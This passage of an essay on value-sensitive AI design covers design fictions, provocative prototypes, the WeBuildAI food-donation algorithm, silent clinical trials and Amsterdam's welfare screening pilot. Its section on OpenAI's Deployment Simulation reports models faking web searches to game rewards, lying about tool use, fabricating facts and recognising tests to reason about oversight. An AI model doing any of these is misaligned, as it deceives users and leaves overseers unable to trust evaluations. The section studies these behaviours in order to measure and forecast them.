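The simplest prototype is a story, and in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) ask people to finish one that stops at a decision. In one example, two parents returning to work order a robot nanny online, copy their friends' settings and start to customise them. The story stops as they consider the robot's personality, skin colour and gender. Participants say what they would choose, and so reveal which values they think are at stake. Liao and Muller had tried the method with only six volunteers and a short workshop, and found that interviews drew out people's reasons well.

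Friedman and colleagues describe more tangible prototypes. Researchers working with homeless young people filmed three ways of presenting brochures, each built around a different value: respect, autonomy or trust. In another project, participants made their own phone designs out of paper and clay. In the most tangible example, researchers pointed webcams at a public place and showed the pictures on large displays in university offices. They could then study the technology in its real setting and ask the people being filmed, who were indirect stakeholders, what they thought.

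In a Wizard of Oz prototype, a person secretly plays the part of the machine. In one study, children played noughts and crosses with a character operated this way, and researchers examined whether the children thought it deserved moral consideration. The method lets a team observe how people behave towards a system the team can't yet build. Its weakness for AI is that the hidden operator understands what people say and makes human mistakes. Unless the team gives the operator a script of machine errors, participants try a better system than the one they will eventually get.

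### Provocative prototypes and the power to refuse

A provocative prototype, or "provotype", exaggerates a conflict so that people have to argue about it, whereas most prototypes are attempts at a good design. *The Challenge of Incorporating End-User Values into Design* (Utterberg Modén, Leino Lindell and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study AI in Swedish secondary schools. The researchers recruited ten teachers as direct users, and ten principals, ten students and ten educational developers as indirect users.

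In a first workshop, participants discussed what they did to make school fair and sketched ways AI might help. The researchers found three tensions in the recordings. Teaching tailored to each student conflicted with using the classroom as a place to work together. Automatic monitoring saved time but lacked the understanding that teachers get from talking to students. Detailed data on students was useful but intruded on their privacy. The researchers built these tensions into three paper provotypes, which participants criticised and then redesigned with scissors, glue and ready-made buttons.

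Teachers insisted that personal contact was irreplaceable. Yet participants were willing to let AI track students' progress, to a degree Utterberg Modén and colleagues describe as "bordering on surveillance", if it kept students from falling behind. The researchers interpret this as participants putting good education for everyone above the privacy of students' data. Participants might well have put privacy first if a questionnaire had asked about it in the abstract.

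The result needs some caution because the researchers chose people who were already interested in AI in education. The final focus groups consisted of teachers, principals or developers, so that stage left out the students, whose data was in question. The task was also to redesign AI tools, so someone who thought a school shouldn't have them at all had no obvious way to express that in a paper interface.

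Developers often let participants change a design without offering them the choice of abandoning it. Even a clear refusal may not bind anyone, as Amsterdam's Participation Council found when it opposed the city's welfare screening model. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of taking part if repeated consultation brings no tangible results. The pacemaker study did let patients choose none of the eight systems. A developer could go further and commit beforehand, for example, to stopping the project if more than a certain share of the people affected reject every version.

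### WeBuildAI: letting stakeholders' models vote

Even a team that wants to act on what it hears can find it hard to turn workshop notes into software. In *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2024) try to solve this for chatbots by having developers and stakeholders jointly make design documents that engineers can use directly. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) went further in *WeBuildAI* and built the algorithm from participants' priorities.

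Their partner was 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that takes surplus food from shops and other donors and sends it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. A dispatcher picks the recipient and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

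The nonprofit wanted an algorithm to lighten this work and spread the food more fairly, but efficiency and equity conflicted. Lee and colleagues measured efficiency by the distance the food travels and equity by how much goes to recipients in greater need. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so it favours organisations whose clients need it less. Sending it where need is greatest may mean longer trips, which make it harder for staff to find drivers.

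Three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors contributed over a year. All but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, although the algorithm was supposed to improve equity for them. Lee and colleagues explained that these clients seldom know how the food reaches them, and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them. Employees of the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead.

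#### How participants built their models

*A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, an earlier study by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, examined how the same service could allocate donations fairly. The researchers chose eight factors from stakeholders' earlier comments: travel time, the recipient's size, its clients' access to fresh food, their income, their poverty rate, the time since the recipient's last donation, the number of recent donations, and the type of food.

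Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions of the form "Which of these two organisations should get this donation?" From the answers, software estimated how much weight the person gave each factor. In symbols, participant *i* gives organisation *x* the score

μᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x,

where x lists the organisation's values on the factors and βᵢ lists the participant's weights. People are not perfectly consistent, so the method treats each answer as a comparison of two scores with some random noise added. The further apart the scores, the more predictable the choice. The software looks for the weights that best fit all the person's answers.

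In a second session, participants wrote explicit rules by assigning points to the factors. Thirteen of them later answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the first model. The researchers then showed participants both models under neutral labels, along with the cases where the two disagreed, and asked which model represented them better. Ten chose the model learned from their comparisons and five chose their own rules.

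The same person could express different values under the two methods. One staff member's rules favoured income and poverty, but in the comparisons she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she considered it closer to what mattered in practice. A developer who had used only the rules would have concluded that she put equity first. One recipient chose his rules instead, because he thought policy should follow from principles, even though they predicted only 76% of his new answers and his learned model predicted 90%.

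*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by some of the same researchers, put the learned models' accuracy at roughly 90% for many of these voters. On the 50 new comparisons, *WeBuildAI* reports accuracies from 56%, little better than chance, to 94%. The volunteer whose model scored 56% had also written a set of rules, which scored 80%. Eight of the 23 participants left before the session in which people compared their models, but the final algorithm still gave a vote to each of their models, which they had never approved.

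#### How the models voted

For each donation, every model ranks all the available organisations, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With *m* organisations, the one a model ranks in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points from that model. Suppose one model ranks a pantry first, a shelter second and a school club third, while another ranks the shelter first, the club second and the pantry third. The pantry gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, the shelter 1 + 2 = 3 and the club 0 + 1 = 1, so the shelter wins. The rule tends to reward options that many voters find acceptable. It has no equivalent of a value dam, though, so an organisation that one group always ranks last can still win on points from the others.

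All but one participant thought the groups should have unequal influence. On average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%, mainly because the staff knew the whole operation. Each group's members split its share evenly. There were three staff members and eight recipients, so each employee had about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient had three. The recipients accepted this process.

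The software shows a dispatcher the top twelve organisations, with their scores and each group's average ranking, and the dispatcher decides. Almost all participants wanted a person to make the final choice, because a dispatcher may know things the factors leave out.

#### What the algorithm changed

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on stored records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

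| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

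Equity improved and the distance fell slightly, even though the two values can conflict. This is probably because the dispatchers' choices had been far from the best available on either measure. They often sent food to organisations they remembered because they had used them recently. A service that could no longer improve on both measures at once would have to give up some of one value to gain more of the other. Much of what looks like a value conflict in an overworked organisation may come from choices that could be improved on both measures, and it's worth checking for this before asking people to make sacrifices.

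These results come from a simulation, which accounted for opening hours and the kinds of food each organisation accepted but couldn't show whether a volunteer would have agreed to the drive. The simulation also compared the algorithm only with dispatchers and random choice. An engineer who gave sensible weights to the same eight factors might have done as well, so the results don't show that participation improved the outcome.

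The stronger evidence for participation is that people learned from one another. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied, and some gave need as much weight as travel time. One employee thought the nonprofit probably heard mostly from people who complained. Staff also discovered that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour larger or mid-sized organisations. Seeing the models didn't always build trust. One volunteer called the algorithm fair but trusted the nonprofit less after learning how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access.

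#### Work since 2019

Lee and colleagues planned to follow the simulation with live use and a larger, more representative group that included clients. The *Current Projects* page of a laboratory at UT Austin describes work with an international food rescue organisation and research into scaling the method while still considering local interests.

Other work has borrowed parts of the approach. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a citizens' committee defined the kinds of impact that projects should have, and these became parameters that affected which projects received funding. Each participant then got a receipt showing how the algorithm had spent their share of a virtual budget. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems built from components that different stakeholders contribute, and suggests that the components could vote by the Borda rule. However, the researchers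 assembled and ran the systems themselves, and they state that they did not put collective governance into practice.

### Why AI is hard to prototype

The food algorithm was unusually easy to prototype because it had eight understandable inputs and anyone could see why it chose one pantry over another. Most AI systems are harder to prototype. Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, attribute this to uncertainty about what a system will be able to do and to the complexity of its outputs. A designer drawing a screen for a chatbot has to invent the answer, and will usually invent a good one, whereas a designer drawing a calendar app knows what will appear on the screen.

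A mock-up in which everything works hides the errors that cause conflict. A paper version of Google's eye-screening tool would probably have shown a nurse a clear photograph followed by a result, and she might have approved of it. The conflict in the Thai clinics came from the photographs that the model rejected and the burden this placed on patients. To find that conflict, a designer would have had to know roughly how often photographs would be rejected and include rejections in the mock-up at that rate, with a queue of people waiting.

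A team that has some test results can show participants typical failures as well as successes, and ask what they would do next. Without test results, the team has to guess what the AI can do, and designers are not especially good at this. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which designers often proposed technically infeasible systems or failed to anticipate value conflicts.

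### Whether language models have made it easier

A team can now write instructions for an existing language model and have a working chatbot within hours. This once required the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person types the replies. Participants can ask questions in their own words, and the prototype makes machine errors without anyone scripting them, which deals with the method's main weakness. But a prototype built on one model is only partial evidence about a product built on another, and a dozen conversations are unlikely to include a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations.

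Language models also affect which ideas designers come up with. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues gave 18 designers 20 minutes to invent an AI tool for their own profession using generative AI. Each designer picked one value to build the idea around. The designers worried that assumptions in the AI they were using, such as a preference for efficiency, would end up in the product. They were also better at recognising possible harms than at describing what it would mean to fulfil their chosen value. This gives some support for looking for value dams (features that some stakeholders strongly oppose) before value flows (features that many stakeholders want). However, the participants were all professional designers working alone, and the exercise did not ask them to weigh competing values among different stakeholders.

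A team can also use a working model to prototype a behaviour policy, a written rule for how a chatbot should act. Suppose the rule is to alert a parent when a teenager mentions self-harm. The team can give a model the rule, show teenagers and parents what it does in a range of conversations, and revise the wording after each round. The food-donation study suggests that people may judge a rule differently once they see specific cases. The staff member who favoured equity when writing rules favoured travel time when she judged cases. Similarly, a parent who approves of the alert rule on paper may feel differently about an alert set off by a song lyric. The team should therefore ask people about both the rule and the model's responses, and treat any difference as a finding.

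Sessions of this kind still favour systems that make a good impression quickly. A chatbot that agrees with everything may please every participant in an hour-long session, which would not reveal the harm to someone who relies on it for months.

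## Silent trials and replayed conversations

A prototype session shows a few people a few invented cases. Silent trials and replay tests instead run the system on thousands of real cases and hide its output from everyone involved in them. Both methods expose faults that stored test data can hide, with little risk. They are less good at finding value conflicts, because many appear only when someone reacts to the output.

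### How a silent trial works

In a silent trial, a hospital feeds live data to a model as patients arrive. The software stores each prediction where staff can't see it, and they treat the patients as usual. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, for example, a model predicted how long each newly admitted heart patient would stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, it ran silently on 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. Public bodies can use the method too, as Amsterdam did when it ran its welfare screening model without consequences for applicants.

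The data come from the hospital where the model will run, so they reflect its scanners, its patients and the gaps in its records. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of such local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in medical AI.

Hiding the predictions also prevents them from changing the outcomes they are checked against. If doctors act on a correct warning and the patient recovers, the records make the warning look like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which this effect made successful models seem to get worse after deployment.

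### A kidney model in Toronto

Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto had built a model for infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Some cases clear up on their own and others need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years. They may add a test that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle and a catheter. The model used a scan to estimate how likely the child was to need surgery, which might spare some children the invasive tests and get others to surgery sooner.

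*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports the model's accuracy as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to a randomly chosen one that did not. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model got 0.90 on the 20% of the original scans that the researchers had set aside for testing.

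The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. The model scored 0.50 on 523 new scans because it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

The researchers first suspected that the patients had changed. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old rather than 61, and more of the kidneys that needed surgery were on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the usual cropping and adjustment did not remove the difference. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial on 711 more, where the AUROC was 0.91. The model identified 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery and correctly ruled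 out surgery for 54% of the others.

In a live trial, doctors would presumably soon have noticed that the model recommended surgery for everyone, but some families might have been badly frightened first. The test on stored images could not have revealed the fault because the images all had the same format.

### Conflicts that hidden predictions can reveal

The Toronto team set the model's cut-off to catch about 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery, since a missed case would be especially harmful. In the second trial, the model missed about two of the 75 scans of such kidneys. It also flagged about 290 of the 636 scans of kidneys that did not need surgery, so those children might not be spared invasive tests. Catching every serious case therefore conflicts with sparing other children these tests, and the trial measures the trade-off. The team could also use the stored predictions to calculate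 the number of missed cases and false alarms at any other cut-off without involving another patient.

A silent trial can also show whether errors fall evenly across groups. Kwong and colleagues compared the model's results by sex, side of the swelling, make of scanner and postal code. Sensitivity was above 90% wherever they could measure it. Specificity varied more, from 48% for children with swelling on the left to 60% for those with swelling on the right. The researchers concluded that every group would benefit.

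Their figures also contain a disparity that these error rates don't show. Among the 336 scans of children with swelling on the left only, 61 showed kidneys that needed surgery. At the reported error rates, the model would flag about 200 of the 336 and be right about nearly three in ten of those. Among the 279 scans of children with swelling on both sides, only one showed a kidney that needed surgery. The model would flag about 118 of them and be right once. This may be acceptable to someone who takes fairness to mean similar error rates, but not to someone who thinks a flag should be equally likely to be right for every family. The hospital could discuss this disagreement about how to specify fairness before any family hears a prediction.

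Small groups make such comparisons unreliable. In the second trial, only six of the scans from girls were of kidneys that needed surgery. The model caught all six, but a model that catches only two-thirds of such kidneys would also catch all six about one time in eleven. Another model, which warns of critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit, caught 83% of events among white patients and 57% among Black patients. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), but the plausible range for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, so the data are compatible with anything from no gap to a very serious one. *P-WIN deployment* presents the model as fair across demographic groups, but it would be sensible to collect more data before calling it fair.

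The outcome that researchers check predictions against can itself depend on a disputed judgement. In Toronto, a kidney counted as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated on it. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement, the family's preferences and changing guidelines. If surgeons operated too readily on one group of children, a model that reproduced their decisions would look accurate.

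### Users and workflow in silent trials

Kwong and colleagues recommend that a silent trial cover four subjects: changes in the data, bias, feasibility in the clinic, and the attitudes of patients and staff. They found that an untrained user could get a prediction in under a minute. They also sent families a questionnaire, and 68% of the 44 who answered supported using AI in their care. Those who did not worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. These objections matter for the design, but the team could have learned of them by asking the same questions without running the model.

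There is no good figure for how often silent trials assess users, workflow or fairness. El Arab and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development, only a few of them silent, and did not count this. The silent studies measured different things. One tested a model for blood tests and tracked admissions and contaminated samples as well as accuracy. The reviewers consider the method useful but not yet standardised. They think it can show how a model behaves locally in real time, but can't establish how clinicians and the model will affect each other in routine care.

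Silent trials can miss harm that arises when people use a model's output. In a study of brain scans that El Arab and colleagues describe, help from a language model improved readers' average performance but also led them to change some decisions wrongly. A silent trial of the same model would have measured how often it was wrong, but not how often it led a reader to abandon a correct answer. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as preparation for randomised trials, which measure whether patients do better.

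A silent run of Google's eye-screening model in the Thai clinics would have shown how many photographs the model rejected, but not how nurses and patients would respond to a rejection.

### Deployment Simulation in five steps

Unlike a kidney scan, a chatbot's answer usually has no later outcome to check it against. OpenAI's replay test, Deployment Simulation, therefore forecasts how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use and compares the forecast with what the model does after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) sets out five steps.

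1. **Sample openings.** The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
2. **Regenerate the next answer.** The candidate model, X, answers the message in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. **Audit for new misbehaviour.** An automated auditor searches the new answers for kinds of misalignment that nobody has listed yet.
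4. **Freeze the estimates.** The team adds any important finding to its list of categories and fixes the grading instructions for each one. A language model then grades the answers. If r_c(X → Y) is the rate of category c when X answers openings taken from Y, the team uses it as the forecast of r_c(X), the rate once X is in live use.
5. **Check after release.** The same graders, with the same instructions, assess live conversations with X. The team asks whether it missed any kind of misbehaviour, whether it got the direction of each change right, and how close the forecast rates were.

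Conventional safety tests use prompts written or chosen for their difficulty. They can show that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice, but not how often users will receive it. A random sample of real conversation openings can show that rate, and it includes requests that no test writer would have thought of.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results apply best to the traffic that remained. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour: eleven kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and nine others, including inventing facts and lying about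 tool use.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment Simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts", real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave, covered nine of the categories, so the two methods could be compared 27 times over three releases. In 13 of these comparisons, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

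Thirteen cases is a small sample, and nine of them came from earlier releases whose outcomes were already available. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to the prompts on that topic, so they predicted no change. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts were right 16 times.

The forecast rates were also reasonably close to the true rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

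However, the simulation did no better overall than simply assuming that each rate would stay as it was with GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study. It came closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. These are seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Category | Simulation's forecast | Forecast assuming no change | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
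| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation came closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Assuming no change is hard to beat when little changes, but a developer who relied on it would have missed the threefold rise in lying about tools, which the simulation forecast almost exactly.

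The timing also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the published forecasts without knowing the results, but too late to inform the launch. The first forecasts beat the challenging prompts in seven of nine categories, though the overall difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). The final analysis, which corrected two errors found after the team had seen the outcomes, gives p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat this as confirmation.

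### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The method's best result was detecting calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the trainers wanted. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit found it when they later simulated that model's release. The same audit could therefore have caught it before users encountered it. However, this is limited evidence that the audit would catch the next new misalignment, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only significant new one they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

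For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved, but it had become three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again after release, with openings from GPT-5.4's own conversations. This splits the error into two factors:

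forecast ÷ actual rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

The first factor measures the effect of using old conversations, since the same model runs in the same simulated setting and only the openings differ. The second measures how far the simulation departs from the live product, since the openings come from the right period and only the setting differs. These two effects can partly cancel each other out.

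Differences between the simulation and the live product caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was that they generated the answers with different software from live ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask next month. But the 2.5 figure applies to a fairly steady period. If a new feature changed what people use ChatGPT for, the openings of old conversations could become a much poorer guide.

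A model that only writes text can do no harm in a replay, but an agent that edits files or sends network requests could cause the damage the test is supposed to prevent. To avoid this, OpenAI has a second language model simulate the tools. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. It gave the second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model lacked these aids, the third model chose the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time.

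### Why models recognise tests but not replays

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which makes the result hard to trust. Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 recognises tests by showing it complete records and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of records from six groups of conventional tests. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In the real conversations it mistook for tests, the user was often trying out a model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

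A model that can identify a test when asked may still not reason about being tested while it answers. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for metagaming, their term for thoughts about oversight. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones. In the conventional tests, the share ranged from 0.8% to 76% and was highest in those designed to elicit cheating or scheming.

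Some of the contrast comes from the choice of tests. One was a mathematics competition, which is easy to tell apart from ordinary chat. OpenAI adds that many of its own conventional tests use prompts from real traffic and do not have this problem. The comparison also had GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations, so it did not test whether a new model would notice something odd when the earlier answers came from another model.

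### Replaying public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations, so outsiders have to trust its account or find other conversations to study. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free use of older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

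WildChat worked less well than recent private data but better than one might expect. Williams and colleagues report that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with 100,000 WildChat openings, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

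WildChat is old and its conversations are short. Sheahan and Carroll found that about two-thirds of their sample had no more than two user messages, and that 3% consisted of a single greeting. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to work with tools, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the right rate, so old chats can bring out some new faults. But an outside auditor would learn little from them about how an agent behaves over a long task.

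Outsiders also can't see the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they look for dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts for concealed uncertainty got much worse. A grader who sees only a confident answer can't easily tell that the model had doubts.

### Why replays miss value conflicts

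No user reads a regenerated answer, so it can't please, mislead or annoy anyone. The replay also stops after one answer. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments, but those estimates concern misbehaviour that a grader can recognise in a single answer. One answer, like an hour-long prototype session, can't show the harm a chatbot does by agreeing with a user for months.

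Of the tracked categories, emotional reliance most closely matches the conflict between what users like and what is good for them. Its actual rate was three times the forecast, and Williams and colleagues do not explain why. Reliance might build up in ways that conversation openings shaped by an older model don't capture, or the cause might be the same technical mismatch that made the forecast for calculator hacking inaccurate.

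The choice of categories is a larger obstacle. All 20 count something an answer should not contain or do, and none counts needless refusals. A model that refused every question about drugs, sex or violence would do very well on the disallowed-content categories, but a nurse who asked it about overdoses would get no help. The regenerated answers would show this conflict between safety and access, but no grader would check for it. This is fairly easy to fix, since OpenAI notes that the method can estimate any property of a model's answers. A developer could count both unsafe answers and needless refusals on the same openings and publish both counts.

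The audit for unknown misbehaviour has a similar limitation because auditors look for conduct they would recognise as wrong. Calculator hacking qualifies, since hardly anyone would defend a pretended search. But if a new model were twice as likely as the old one to tell users to see a doctor, an auditor might see nothing to report, even though some users would be grateful and others would find the advice patronising or be unable to afford the visit.

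Sheahan and Carroll faced this kind of disagreement when they compared 15 models from four companies. Companies differ on what content is permissible, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge what counted as misaligned instead of using OpenAI's categories. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, an automated auditing tool made by Anthropic, for the 11 models that appeared in both. This suggests that the ranking is not just a product of one method. It does not show whose standard is right, and Sheahan and Carroll concede that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

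Some of the people affected are also missing from the material. A parent worried about a teenager's chats does not appear in them as a user, and neither does a colleague whose character someone asks ChatGPT to assess. People who stopped using the product have left no recent conversations. Removing identifying details protects users' privacy but makes it harder to check whether the model serves one group worse than another. Language is still visible in the text, so a team could compare error and refusal rates for openings in English and in Thai, for example, much as the Toronto team compared boys and girls.

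A team could also show people the old and new models' answers to the same opening and ask which they prefer, and why. Teenagers and parents, or nurses and patients, might well choose differently. Conversations from WildChat would suit these sessions better than private ones, because WildChat's contributors agreed to publication.

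## A limited live trial: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

In 2023, Amsterdam tested a machine-learning model called Slimme Check ("Smart Check") on welfare applicants. The model selected applications for investigation. Before the trial, the city had consulted representatives of the people affected, run the model silently on earlier applications, and corrected a bias that this run revealed. In live use, the model showed a bias in the opposite direction, and the city ended the trial.

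Outsiders can follow this trial unusually closely because the city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the fullest account of their findings, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the calculations. Privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them and sent back the totals.

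### What the city wanted from the model

In the ordinary process, a caseworker reads each application and sends the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, told the journalists that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

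Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and treat groups more fairly than its caseworkers did. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. People who receive too much benefit have to repay the excess, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) presents preventing such debts as the main aim.

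The city had good reason to be careful. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, with the help of an algorithm. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

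Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns a separate effect for each input, and sometimes for pairs of inputs, then adds the effects to produce a score, so staff can see which inputs raised the score. It used 15 inputs, including whether someone had applied for or received benefits before, the value of their assets, and how many addresses they had on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 counted as "worth investigating".

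The model was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose Civic AI Lab the city consulted, points out that it could therefore pick up any prejudices in them. The city also admitted that its labels for whether a past case had deserved investigation were partly a matter of interpretation.

### The Participation Council's advice to stop

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The Council was an advisory body of up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. The city presented the plan to the Council in autumn 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

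The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections from the Council. The Council thought that inputs such as year of birth made the model discriminatory. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate to finding a few irregular applications, and in its letter it put the fraudulent share at only about 3%. Finally, it objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

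The city addressed the objections that could be resolved by changing the model. It reduced the number of inputs, removed age and handled personal data more carefully. According to the legal scholar Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, the application form also told people about Smart Check and let them opt out, but nobody did. Applicants may have trusted the system, but they may also have skipped the notice or feared that refusing would look suspicious.

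But the city rejected the advice to stop, and it did little about democratic control. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

According to openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a crucial role in the project. It improved the model, though the Council had not asked for a better one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Council would ever have supported Smart Check, and put this down to emotion and the fear of another scandal. He may be right about the emotion, but the objection about proportionality would apply even to a perfectly unbiased model, so no bias test could resolve it.

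### A run without consequences

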